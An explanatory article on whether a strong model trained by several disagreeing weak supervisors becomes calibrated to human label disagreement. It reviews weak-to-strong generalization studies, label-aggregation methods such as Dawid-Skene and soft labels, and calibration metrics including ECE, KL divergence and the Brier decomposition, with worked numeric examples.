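# Weak supervisors that disagree as people do, and whether they calibrate a strong model to human disagreement

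## What does it mean for disagreeing weak supervisors to train a strong model?

In research on weak-to-strong generalization, a less capable model (the weak supervisor) labels a set of examples, and a more capable model (the strong model, or student) trains on those labels. The student often becomes more accurate than its supervisor. Researchers at OpenAI introduced this set-up in 2023 as a stand-in for a problem they expected in the future, when people would have to supervise AI systems whose work they could no longer check.

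People asked whether a comment is abusive, or whether one sentence follows from another, often give different answers, and sometimes several of those answers are reasonable. A single weak supervisor gives only one opinion, so one natural extension is to use several that differ from one another, in the hope that their differences can stand in for the differences among people. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed using a group of weak models to simulate human opinion in this way. The question here is whether a strong model trained by such a group is calibrated to human disagreement, meaning that its probabilities match the real spread of opinion. For example, if 62 people in 100 would call a comment abusive, a calibrated model would give "abusive" a probability near 62%.

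### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran their experiment in three steps:

1. They took a small pretrained language model and fine-tuned it (trained it further, on one task) on the true labels for half of a dataset. This model then predicted labels for the other half. Those predictions are the weak labels.
2. They fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on the weak labels. This student never received the true ones.
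3. They fine-tuned the same large model on true labels, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called this the ceiling.

Their score for the outcome is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor gets 70% of test items right, the student 82% and the ceiling model 90%, then PGR is (82 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

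Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language benchmarks, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered around half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modeling, which is predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

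Burns and colleagues suggest informally that a student can outperform its only source of labels because pretraining has already given the large model most of the ability it needs, so the weak labels only have to indicate the right task. But the student could instead learn to imitate its supervisor. With unlimited training data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should reproduce the supervisor's errors too, and PGR should fall to zero. A later post, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who only considers grammatical sentences cannot predict the typos, and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught.

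The typo comparison fits disagreement less well, because a minority opinion can look a lot like a typo in the training data. A student that doesn't reproduce its supervisors' mistakes might also fail to reproduce the valid opinion of the 13 people in 100 who disagree.

PGR would not reveal this, because Burns and colleagues turned every language benchmark into a two-way choice with one correct answer and measured accuracy. If people split 62 to 38 in favor of "abusive", a student that gives that label a probability of 99% and a student that gives it 62% pick the same answer, so they have the same accuracy and PGR. For one inference benchmark, the team also merged two of the three possible answers, "neutral" and "contradiction", which removed any disagreement between them before training began.

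### What a split vote can mean

Suppose a hundred people each pick one label for the comment "You people never learn", and 62 choose "abusive", 25 choose "rude but acceptable" and 13 choose "harmless". These shares (0.62, 0.25, 0.13) are the human label distribution for that comment.

A split like this can come from error, ambiguity or a difference of values, and different mixtures of the three can produce the same counts. Some people may have skimmed the comment or clicked the wrong button, which is error. The split is partly due to ambiguity if some took "you people" to mean an ethnic group and others took it to mean the supporters of a losing football club, since the comment alone doesn't settle which is meant. People who read the comment the same way may still differ in values, because some hold a stricter view of how people may talk to each other.

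Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for the plausible part of such splits, and kept "error" for things like slips of attention. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be valid. Other schemes overlap with hers, such as the one in *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which separates sources of disagreement in the data, the task and the annotators (the people who supply the labels). *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) lists part-of-speech tagging among the tasks where people differ, so the phenomenon is not confined to matters of taste.

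Carelessness does not explain all of the disagreement between people. The best evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether a statement follows from a passage (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of several thousand items. About 40% of applicants for the inference items failed the entry test, and the researchers included easy check items throughout and blocked people who kept getting them wrong. Large splits remained despite this screening. For example, one passage describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety with the parachute. Fifty people chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. Random slips alone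 would not produce such an even split among workers who were about 92% accurate on the easy items. Nie and colleagues also had a second, entirely separate group of 100 people label a sample of the items, and the share choosing each label was close to that in the first group.

Their data also shows that a narrow majority can change with more votes. Nie and colleagues chose inference items on which only three of the five original annotators agreed. With 100 votes, the winning label changed on 25% of the items from one source and 32% of those from the other. In one item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the original five annotators accepted that she is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 in the larger group chose neutral.

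Still, a reproducible split is not always worth learning, and a model can be well calibrated to one that isn't. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) sorted the likely causes of disagreement in 450 of these items, plus 60 that never had a majority label. In one item, Sir James nods after someone calls a thing absurd, and people judged whether it follows that Sir James thinks it absurd. The votes were 63 entailment, 35 neutral and 2 contradiction, and it is easy to sympathize with both large groups. In another, people judged the question "What is the place of virtue?" against the question "Where is art?". The votes were 1 entailment, 59 neutral and 40 contradiction, but nobody has defined what would make two questions contradictory instead of neutral, so the 40 probably reflect a gap in the instructions. A model that matched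 those shares perfectly would have learned to reproduce the effects of that gap. Jiang and de Marneffe also doubt that a full distribution is always the best thing to predict, since some uses, such as automatic fact-checking, need a single decision.

### Three kinds of training target

To train a strong model on the "You people" comment, someone has to turn all this into a target that the training pushes the model's output toward.

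The oldest approach is to reduce the answers to one label. A majority vote gives the comment the hard label "abusive" and discards the other 38 answers. It also counts every annotator equally, however accurate they are. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had a better method for medical records, where several doctors might record different answers from the same patient and nobody could look up the true one. Their model assigns each item one hidden true category and each annotator a table of error rates, which gives how often that person answers *b* when the truth is *a*. The fitting procedure starts with a guess at the true categories, uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates, uses those to improve the guess, and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

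Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a small case in which this overturns the majority. There are two categories, and 80% of all items belong to category 2. Two annotators answer 1 and a third answers 2. But the first two are unreliable: on items that really belong to category 2 they answer 1 in 40% and 30% of cases. Multiplying how common each category is by the probability of each annotator's answer gives:

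- category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Scaled to add up to one, category 1 gets a probability of 0.11, even though it won the vote two to one.

That 0.11 is the Dawid-Skene model's uncertainty about a single hidden true label, not a measure of disagreement. Suppose, for illustration, that each annotator of the abusive comment picks the true label 60% of the time and each of the two wrong ones 20% of the time, and that the three labels are equally common. Each vote for "abusive" over "rude but acceptable" then multiplies the odds by three. If ten people split 6/3/1, the Dawid-Skene probability of "abusive" is about 96%. If a hundred split 62/25/13, the odds against "rude but acceptable" are 3 to the power of 37, more than 10 to the power of 17 to one. Adding voters makes the vote shares more precise, but it makes the Dawid-Skene estimate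 more certain even if the shares barely change. This happens because the model assumes that annotators answer independently of one another given the true label. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) states this assumption explicitly. It is sensible for a patient's medical history, but a comment that people can legitimately read in two ways may have no single true label.

The alternative is to train on the vote shares. *Beyond Black & White* (Fornaciari, Uma and colleagues, 2021) defines soft labels as probability distributions over the annotators' labels. For the comment, the soft label is (0.62, 0.25, 0.13).

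A strong model can also be trained on the outputs of several weak supervisors, with no human votes on the item. Suppose three models give the comment probabilities of (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) and (0.51, 0.30, 0.19). Their average, the ensemble mean, is (0.62, 0.25, 0.13). I chose favorable numbers to get this average, and real supervisors need not produce it. Even with these numbers, if each supervisor passes on only its top answer, all three labels are "abusive" and the spread is lost.

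| Target for the invented comment | Abusive | Rude but acceptable | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 100 people | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dawid-Skene estimate (illustrative error rates) | almost 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Vote shares of 100 people | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Mean of three supervisors' probabilities | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Top answers of the same three supervisors | 1 | 0 | 0 |

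"Aggregated" labels can be either single labels or soft ones. Plank uses "aggregation" for methods that end in one label, while *Aggregating Soft Labels from Crowd Annotations Improves Uncertainty Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (2022) uses the term for combining soft labels. The claim that an ensemble "beats aggregated human labels" could therefore mean that it beats the majority vote or that it beats the vote shares. The majority vote is easy to beat at matching human opinion because it discards minority views before training starts, whereas the vote shares are very hard to beat because they estimate that opinion directly. Uma and colleagues found that the choice also affects training results. With many careful judgments per item, training on soft labels worked better than training on single labels, which they called "aggregated".

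### When would anyone need the supervisors?

If people can label the items, the obvious alternative to a group of weak models is to ask them. Nie and colleagues paid up to about 50 cents for ten judgments, so a hundred opinions on one item would cost up to about five dollars. That is expensive for a million items but affordable for a few thousand. The weak models are worth using only if they are a better option than paying people at that price.

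The case for weak supervisors is strongest where no person can do the labeling. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, where someone has to judge whether the code is safe to run and does what the user wanted. People could vote on that, but many of the votes would be guesses, and the split would reflect their confusion more than their values. The ideal target would be the spread of opinion among people who understood the code, but there is no way to collect it. The method is therefore hardest to check where it is most needed, because any test has to use items that people can judge, and someone then has to argue that the result carries over to items they can't.

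On items of that sort, the overall question breaks into three that researchers can test separately:

- Do the supervisors disagree as people do? They would have to differ on the items that divide people, and in similar proportions. The original recipe gives some reason for doubt. If every supervisor trains on the same true labels, as in step 1 above, then the differences left between them may come mostly from what each model got wrong, with no difference of reading or values behind them.
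- Does training pass the disagreement on? Even a perfect set of supervisors is no use if the student treats the minority answers as typos.
- Does the result beat simpler targets? The comparison has to include vote shares as well as the majority vote, and also a lone supervisor, since the weak labels that Burns and colleagues used on language tasks were already class probabilities and not bare answers.

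An ensemble could win that last comparison just by making the student less confident on every item, without any information about which items people disagree on. When the models' predictions are averaged, the top probability is never higher than the average of the models' own top probabilities, and it is lower whenever the models favor different answers. If the student is overconfident, that drop in confidence alone might move it closer to the human shares.

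## How is calibration to human disagreement measured?

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which compares how confident a model is with how often it is right. A model's confidence on an item is the probability it gives to its own top answer. To compute ECE, researchers sort the test items into bins by confidence (50% to 60%, 60% to 70% and so on) and look at the gap in each bin:

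ECE = sum over bins of (share of items in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident on each of 100 items and gets 90 of them right, the gap is zero. Computing accuracy requires a correct answer for every item, and researchers normally use the majority vote. ECE therefore measures calibration to the majority vote, and it can be badly misleading about calibration to human disagreement.

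Suppose people split 90/10 on item A and 60/40 on item B. A model that reproduces both splits has a confidence of 0.9 on A and 0.6 on B. Its top answer matches the majority both times, so its accuracy is 1. The gaps between accuracy and confidence are 0.1 and 0.4, which average to an ECE of 0.25. A model that assigns 100% to the majority answer on both items has a perfect ECE of 0, even though it leaves out the minority entirely.

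### The case against majority ECE

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, made this into a general argument:

1. Each item has a distribution of labels in the population, and each annotator's label is an independent draw from it. Where people disagree, no label has a probability of 1.
2. A model that predicts exactly this distribution for every item should count as perfectly calibrated.
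3. The top answer of such a model is always the majority answer, so its accuracy against majority labels is 100% in every bin.
4. Its confidence is below 100% wherever people disagree.
5. Its ECE is therefore above zero on any test set with disagreement, and the only way to lower it is to move the probabilities away from the human shares.

They checked this on part of ChaosNLI, a set of inference items for which Nie and colleagues collected 100 votes each. An "oracle" that outputs the vote shares had an ECE of 0.25. Since its accuracy is 1 by construction, the average majority was about 75%. RoBERTa, a language model that they fine-tuned in the ordinary way, scored 0.14 and so looked better calibrated than the human vote shares themselves. The oracle also did worse than RoBERTa on classwise ECE, which checks each answer separately but still treats the majority label as the truth.

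The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which a defender of majority ECE could reject. Someone who knows that people split 60/40 on an item can be almost certain which answer the majority will pick. If a model's job is to predict the majority, its confidence on that item should therefore be near 1, and 0.6 is too low. But calibration to human disagreement requires the model's probabilities to match the share of people who choose each answer. For that purpose, 0.6 is correct, majority ECE is the wrong score, and premise 2 holds.

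Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, accept the criticism of majority labels but keep ECE. They replace each item's majority label with a random draw from its votes, compute ECE, and average over 100 draws. This reverses the scores on items A and B. The model that reproduces both splits gets about 0, because its top answer agrees with the drawn vote 90% of the time on A and 60% of the time on B. The model that is always certain gets about 0.25.

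The two versions of ECE can move in opposite directions. Tao and colleagues made a toy dataset with three clusters of points, where everyone agrees on the outer two and people split 70/30 on the middle one. They trained a small network on majority labels and then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a network's raw scores by a single number (the temperature) before they become probabilities. The temperature fitted to majority labels was 0.62, and any temperature below 1 makes every prediction more confident. The scaling lowered majority ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised ECE against drawn votes from 6.26% to 9.64%.

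### Scores that use the vote shares

ECE against drawn votes still scores only the model's top answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) scored models with four measures that use the whole human label distribution. In the formulas below, h_k is the share of people who give answer k to an item, and p_k is the probability the model assigns to that answer.

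- **KL divergence** is the sum over answers of h_k × log(h_k / p_k), averaged over items. It is zero only when the model matches the shares exactly, and infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose.
- **The Brier score against the shares** is the sum over answers of (p_k − h_k)², averaged over items. It is also zero only for an exact match, but it can never exceed 2.
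- **Per-class distributional ECE** takes one answer at a time, sorts the items into bins by p_k, and measures the gap between the average p_k and the average h_k in each bin. It then averages these gaps, weighted by the number of items, over all answers.
- **Entropy correlation** uses entropy, −(sum over answers of p_k × log₂ p_k), which is 0 when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer has the same. The measure is the correlation, across items, between the entropy of the model's prediction and the entropy of the human shares.

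Baan and colleagues used a simpler distance, half the sum of |p_k − h_k|, which is how much of the model's probability would have to move to other answers to match the human distribution.

These measures can disagree a lot, as four invented models show on items A and B (the KL figures use natural logarithms):

| Model | Prediction on A | Prediction on B | Majority ECE | KL | Brier | Distributional ECE | Entropy correlation |
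|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches both splits | 90/10 | 60/40 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always certain | 100/0 | 100/0 | 0 | infinite | 0.17 | 0.25 | undefined |
| Same prediction twice | 75/25 | 75/25 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.045 | 0 | undefined |
| Overconfident | 98/2 | 80/20 | 0.11 | 0.094 | 0.046 | 0.14 | 1 |

With only two items, a correlation is always 1, −1 or undefined, so that column would be less extreme in a real test. It still shows a real weakness, because the overconfident model gets a perfect entropy correlation even though it gives the minority on item B only half its actual share. The correlation depends on which items have more entropy than others, not on whether the amount of entropy is right.

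### Right on average, wrong on each item

The model that predicts 75/25 for both items has a distributional ECE of zero because people choose the majority answer 75% of the time across the two items. But its predictions don't distinguish B, the contested item, from the other one, so a website could not use them to pick out contested comments for a human moderator. ECE against drawn votes would not reveal this problem either.

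The Brier score does catch it, and splitting the score into three parts shows why. Kohli adapts a standard decomposition for this:

Brier = reliability − resolution + variance

Reliability and resolution are computed over groups of items that received the same prediction. Reliability is the squared difference between a group's prediction and its average human share, so lower is better. Resolution is the squared difference between a group's average human share and the average over the whole test set, so higher is better. The variance term is the squared difference between each item's human share and that overall average, and it doesn't depend on the model. All three parts are summed over answers and averaged over items.

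On A and B, the overall average is 75/25 and each item lies 0.15 away from it, so the variance term is 2 × 0.15² = 0.045. The full accounts are:

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Variance | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches both splits | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Always certain | 0.125 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.17 |
| Same prediction twice | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Overconfident | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.046 |

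The bottom two models have nearly the same Brier score for opposite reasons. One has the right level of confidence and can't tell the items apart, while the other tells them apart and is too confident on both. (With real models, the predictions in a bin differ slightly and the parts only add up approximately.)

This can test whether an ensemble scores better only by making the student less confident on every item. Softening all predictions by the same rule can improve reliability, but it doesn't change resolution, because the same items still share a prediction. An ensemble that carries information about which items divide people should also raise resolution or entropy correlation.

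Baan and colleagues used temperature scaling to soften RoBERTa's predictions uniformly. Majority ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance to the vote shares only fell from 0.26 to 0.22, even though they had picked the best temperature on the test items. The largest errors shrank, but fewer items matched the vote shares almost perfectly. On average, RoBERTa went from being less uncertain than people to being more uncertain.

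Kohli calls the variance term "irreducible", which is a confusing name. A model that matches every split gets a Brier score of 0 because its resolution cancels the term. The term would also be zero if people split 60/40 on every item, even though they would disagree on all of them.

When the score compares predictions with single votes instead of shares, *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) splits it into a calibration loss, a grouping loss and an irreducible loss. Grouping loss comes from items that get the same prediction but have different true probabilities. In the paper's example, a model gives everyone in a group a 60% risk of cancer, and 60% of the group has it, but the rate is 100% in one subgroup and 20% in another. In the terms used above, grouping loss is the variance term minus resolution, which is 0.045 for the model that predicts 75/25 twice. Irreducible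 loss remains because nobody can predict one person's vote with certainty, even knowing the shares. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.18 on item A and 0.48 on item B, or 0.33 on average. The model that matches both splits therefore has a Brier score of 0 against the shares and 0.33 against single votes.

Brier scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Kohli's variance term for ChaosNLI is 0.247, so a model that predicted the dataset's average vote shares for every item would score about 0.25 against each item's actual shares. Tao and colleagues report scores of about 0.5 on the same dataset, even after their best corrections. Their formula uses vote shares, but with scores that high, they probably scored predictions against single votes.

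### A model's doubt and people's division

Suppose 80 people in 100 say that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and 20 say Canberra. A model calibrated to human disagreement gives Sydney 80%, whereas a model whose probabilities express doubt about the right answer should give Canberra nearly 100%. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers use the same output for both purposes, often without saying which they mean, and argued that one distribution can't represent both. It proposed using the model's main output to show how people divide, and estimating the chance of an error separately.

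*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) points out that a 60% vote share for an answer is a calibrated probability of correctness only if answers with that share turn out to be correct 60% of the time. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that when a true answer exists and annotators make mistakes, label errors bias expected calibration error (ECE), and neither averaging the labels nor taking a majority vote removes the bias in general.

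A model can also be uncertain about how much people disagree. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns each X-ray in a large group a 50% chance of needing a cast. Perhaps every X-ray is ambiguous and doctors would divide evenly on it, or perhaps half clearly need a cast, half clearly don't, and the model fails to separate them. With one doctor's label per X-ray, half the labels are "yes" in both cases, so the data looks the same. With two independent labels per X-ray, the doctors disagree on half the X-rays in the first case and on none in the second.

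Tao and colleagues found that one random vote per item was enough to choose a good temperature. With RoBERTa on ChaosNLI, ECE against drawn votes was 2.82% using one vote per item, 3.22% using the full shares and 10.55% using majority labels. But temperature scaling only has to get the averages right. Finding out which items with the same prediction are contested requires at least two votes on each.

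The same ambiguity affects a group of weak supervisors. Suppose half of them assign "abusive" a probability of 100% and the other half assign it 0%. Ahdritz and colleagues treat an ensemble as a set of guesses about the true distribution, so on their account this pattern means that the answer is clear but the ensemble hasn't identified it. If each supervisor stands for a person, as Cui and colleagues proposed, the pattern means that people are evenly divided. Only a comparison with human votes on the same items can show which interpretation is correct.

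In *Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024), a model abstains when its predicted distribution is far from an estimate of how the crowd would vote. The usual rule is to abstain when the model's top probability is low. If the crowd would split 60/40 and the model predicts 95/5, the usual rule lets it answer, but the crowd-based rule can make it abstain. If the model also predicts 60/40, it can answer under the crowd-based rule, though the usual rule may make it abstain.

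The crowd-based rule for abstaining did about as well as or better than existing rules on natural language inference and hate speech detection. It depends on a good estimate of how the crowd would vote, so it is useful once a model is already calibrated to human disagreement, but it isn't an easy way to calibrate one.

### Scoring with votes that training never used

Even with 100 votes, the vote shares on an item partly reflect chance. If a method is trained and tested on the same votes, it gets credit for reproducing that chance variation. In the extreme case, if an ensemble's outputs and the vote shares were both scored against those same votes, the vote shares would get a perfect score because they would be compared with themselves.

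Keeping the test items separate from the training items removes most of this problem, but the same annotators may still have labeled both sets. A model could then get credit for learning their habits, such as choosing "neutral" when in a hurry. Kohli therefore also built the training shares from 80 of the 100 annotators and scored every model against the other 20, and the conclusions stayed the same.

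Scores based on fewer votes are noisier. With m new votes per item, even a model that predicts the population's shares exactly has an expected Brier score of (1 − sum of squared shares) / m. For items A and B, that is 0.33/20, or about 0.017, with 20 votes, and 0.066 with five. The five-vote figure is larger than the 0.045 gap between the matching model and the one that predicts 75/25 twice. On average, this sampling error adds the same amount to every model's score, so it doesn't favor any of them, but a test with few votes per item needs many more items to show a difference. Few votes also distort entropy, because three people will agree unanimously on a 60/40 item 28% of the time, making it look undisputed.

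New annotators from the same pool also can't show whether the shares hold for people outside that pool. Baan and colleagues note that treating all annotators as draws from one distribution is a simplification. A 50/50 split might come from two groups that are each unanimous, and new annotators drawn from the same mix of groups would reproduce the split without revealing the groups.

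## What has been tried with several weak supervisors, and what was measured?

Cui and colleagues gave two reasons for replacing one weak supervisor with several. Different models make different mistakes, so a group of them can compensate for each other's mistakes. People also disagree on tasks that have no agreed standard, and a group of models might simulate that disagreement.

The two reasons require the student to treat a split between supervisors in opposite ways. It should ignore a minority view that is wrong, but reproduce one that represents a reasonable opinion. The experiments that followed tested only the first reason.

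Cui and colleagues argue for the second reason by treating each weak model's label as one observation from the distribution of all human opinions. Annotators and models both cost money, so each item will only ever have a few observations, and these can misrepresent the whole distribution. They therefore have the student predict a Dirichlet distribution over the possible label shares for each item, so that patterns from the whole dataset can make up for the missing opinions.

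This helps with the size of the sample, but it doesn't show that the sample comes from the right population. Collecting 500 labels from language models instead of five would only give a larger sample of what language models answer. These labels estimate human opinion only if models vary in the way people do, which Cui and colleagues assumed and never checked.

### The experiments of Cui and colleagues

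The main test used SciQ, a set of 13,679 science exam questions with four answer options each. Cui and colleagues turned it into a yes/no task in which the model judges whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. As supervisors, they fine-tuned five small language models on the same 5,000 labeled examples: GPT2-Large (0.8 billion parameters), BLOOM-1B1 and TinyLlama (1.1 billion each), OPT-1.3B, and Pythia-1.4B. The supervisors got between 68.5% and 73.1% of the 1,000 test items right. The student, Qwen-7B, reached 89.8% when trained on true labels.

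The student then trained on the supervisors' labels for another 5,000 examples. Cui and colleagues compared three ways of combining the labels, with three random seeds for each:

- **Naive:** compute the student's loss against each supervisor's label separately, and average the losses.
- **FlyingSquid:** use an existing method that estimates how accurate the supervisors are and how far their answers are correlated, without any true labels. It produces a probability for a hidden correct answer. Like the Dawid-Skene estimate, this expresses doubt about one true label and not a share of opinion.
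- **Bayesian:** train the student to predict the Dirichlet distribution described above.

They ran each version with and without an auxiliary confidence loss, a training term that rewards the student for agreeing with its own top answer.

In a second task, using the SLURP dataset, the models extracted details from commands to a home assistant. Given "remind me about my business meeting at 3 and 45 pm", the model should return the time, "3 and 45 pm". The student was Llama-2-7B. The score, SLU-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for answers that are nearly right. FlyingSquid only handles yes/no tasks, so Cui and colleagues replaced it with **joint decoding**. Each supervisor generates five outputs, all the supervisors score all 25, and the output with the best score becomes the student's only target.

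With five supervisors, the students scored as follows:

| Source of the student's labels | SciQ accuracy, no auxiliary loss | SciQ accuracy, auxiliary loss | SLURP F1, no auxiliary loss | SLURP F1, auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single supervisor | 0.832 | 0.843 | 0.702 | 0.696 |
| Naive | 0.832 | 0.853 | 0.716 | 0.694 |
| FlyingSquid | 0.832 | 0.855 | – | – |
| Joint decoding | – | – | 0.671 | 0.675 |
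| Bayesian | 0.831 | 0.866 | 0.718 | 0.721 |
| True labels (ceiling) | 0.898 | 0.898 | 0.748 | 0.748 |

The Bayesian student with the auxiliary loss has the best score on both tasks. On SciQ its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.828, compared with 0.754 for the naive method and 0.768 for FlyingSquid. Its lead over FlyingSquid is 11 questions in 1,000. Cui and colleagues report that the Bayesian student led with all three seeds, so the lead is less likely to come from a lucky training run, but every run used the same 1,000 test questions.

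Without the auxiliary loss, the Bayesian method has no real advantage. The three group methods score about the same on SciQ, and on SLURP the Bayesian student leads the naive one by 0.002, less than the variation between seeds, which is more than 0.01. The pattern repeats on CosmosQA, a set of commonsense questions about short passages, where Cui and colleagues used only three supervisors, with accuracies of about 65%, and the ceiling was 84.7%. Without the auxiliary loss, the Bayesian student reached 69.4%, FlyingSquid 69.9% and naive 69.1%. With the loss, the Bayesian student reached 76.0% (a PGR of 0.571), FlyingSquid only 70.6%, and a student supervised only by Pythia 73.1%.

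The gain depends on combining the Bayesian loss with the student's own predictions, by including the student's top answer alongside the supervisors' labels when estimating the label distribution. This is a sensible way to use a student that is stronger than its supervisors, but the gain is then hard to attribute to a better estimate of how the supervisors differ. Scores stayed level without the auxiliary loss, but that doesn't show that the Bayesian method fails to capture those differences, because a student could capture them very well and still pick the same top answers.

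Comparing PGR between groups of different sizes is also risky. The naive student with five supervisors is more accurate than the Bayesian student with three (0.853 against 0.850), but its PGR is slightly lower (0.754 against 0.756). This is because Cui and colleagues average PGR over the supervisors in the group, and the two they added were the most accurate of the five, which leaves a smaller gap to recover. The Bayesian student's improvement from 0.850 with three supervisors to 0.866 with five could therefore come from the number of supervisors or from their quality.

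Adding a supervisor can also make the student worse. With joint decoding on SLURP, the student scored 0.711 with four supervisors and 0.671 with TinyLlama as a fifth. When TinyLlama could propose outputs but not score them, the student's score recovered to 0.706. TinyLlama was apparently bad at judging outputs, and joint decoding gives the student a single target, so the other supervisors' preferences couldn't offset a bad choice.

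On SLURP, Cui and colleagues also weighted the supervisors by performance, with weights from 0.1 to 0.3. This gave a PGR of 0.668, against 0.589 with equal weights, but the spread between seeds was larger than the difference. Weighting by performance makes sense if the supervisors differ in reliability, but if they stand for people with different values, it gives some people up to three times the weight of others because they agree more often with an answer key.

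In the SLURP experiments, the student scored higher when its targets included the supervisor's uncertainty. Trained on bare outputs with no probabilities attached, it scored 0.656, worse than most of the supervisors. Adding the supervisor's probability for each chosen word fragment raised the score to 0.704, and filling in probabilities for the alternatives raised it to 0.721. But these last probabilities were the student's own predictions, rescaled to fit, so the targets included a supervisor's confidence in its output but no information about which other answers it had considered.

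### What disagreement meant in these experiments

Cui and colleagues measured how much their supervisors disagreed. On SciQ, any two gave the same answer about 75% of the time. On SLURP, where free-text answers are harder to match, the highest agreement between two models was 0.56 on a scale based on edit distance. Cui and colleagues concluded that the models complement each other well because they don't make the same mistakes.

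The 75% agreement figure supports that conclusion less than it seems to. On a yes/no question with a known answer, two supervisors disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. Each supervisor is wrong about 29% of the time on average, so a pair makes about 58 errors per 100 questions. Disagreements account for 25 of those errors, so the other 33 must come from about 16 questions that both get wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 8. One supervisor is right on some of the questions another gets wrong, but they share about twice as many mistakes as they would if their errors were independent.

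Supervisors on SciQ therefore disagree only when one of them is wrong. The questions have no second valid reading, so the best student is one that removes the disagreement completely. The same holds for CosmosQA and SLURP as Cui and colleagues scored them, with one correct answer per item. CosmosQA asks for common-sense conclusions that readers could reasonably dispute, but the yes/no version counts any such dispute as an error.

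Training also did little to make the supervisors differ as people do, because all five learned each task from the same true labels, as in the original recipe. They differed in architecture and pretraining text.

The kind of errors a supervisor makes affects its student, even at the same accuracy. OPT-1.3B was slightly less accurate than GPT2-Large on SciQ (69.9% against 71.7%), yet with the auxiliary loss its student did better (84.1% against 82.8%). Burns and colleagues had studied this directly by flipping enough true labels to match a weak model's error rate, choosing the items at random, by length, or by the strong model's confidence. The students' results varied widely. Students trained with random flips often kept improving throughout training and did not learn the errors, while those trained on a real weak model's errors often improved at first and then started to copy them.

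A group's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what its student will learn, and an even poorer guide to the student's calibration to human disagreement. Cui and colleagues measured only accuracy, SLU-F1 and PGR. The fourth version of their preprint reports no expected calibration error (ECE), KL divergence or human label distributions. They describe part of the Bayesian loss as a way to "calibrate uncertainty estimation", but they never score the resulting uncertainty. Their student outputs a full distribution for every item, so they could have computed majority ECE from their existing SciQ results. Measuring calibration to human disagreement would have required a different dataset, with many votes per item.

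They list the small number of supervisors and the need to try other applications as limitations, but don't mention a comparison with people. They also suggest that a group of weak models helps reduce gender and racial bias, and that users could swap in new models as social norms change. Both ideas depend on the student reflecting the views of the people its supervisors represent, which none of the experiments tested.

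### A second team's attempt with the Bayesian method

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, compared the Bayesian method with several others, including their own, RAVEN. They mainly studied supervisors labeling data unlike their training data, such as photographs from a new camera location or medical questions from another country's exams.

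The Bayesian student was less accurate than its own supervisors in all seven text classification comparisons, including two where the supervisors were labeling familiar data. In one of those two, small Llama supervisors classified the sentiment of product reviews with 69.7% accuracy. A larger Llama student reached 70.3% when it trained on the plain average of three supervisors and 66.3% with the Bayesian method.

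This doesn't refute the SciQ result, because the two teams ran different experiments. Jeon and colleagues wrote their own code for the Bayesian method. They also describe training only a final classifier on top of a frozen student, whereas Cui and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model. In most of Jeon and colleagues' experiments, the supervisors were copies of one model that differed only in their random training seed.

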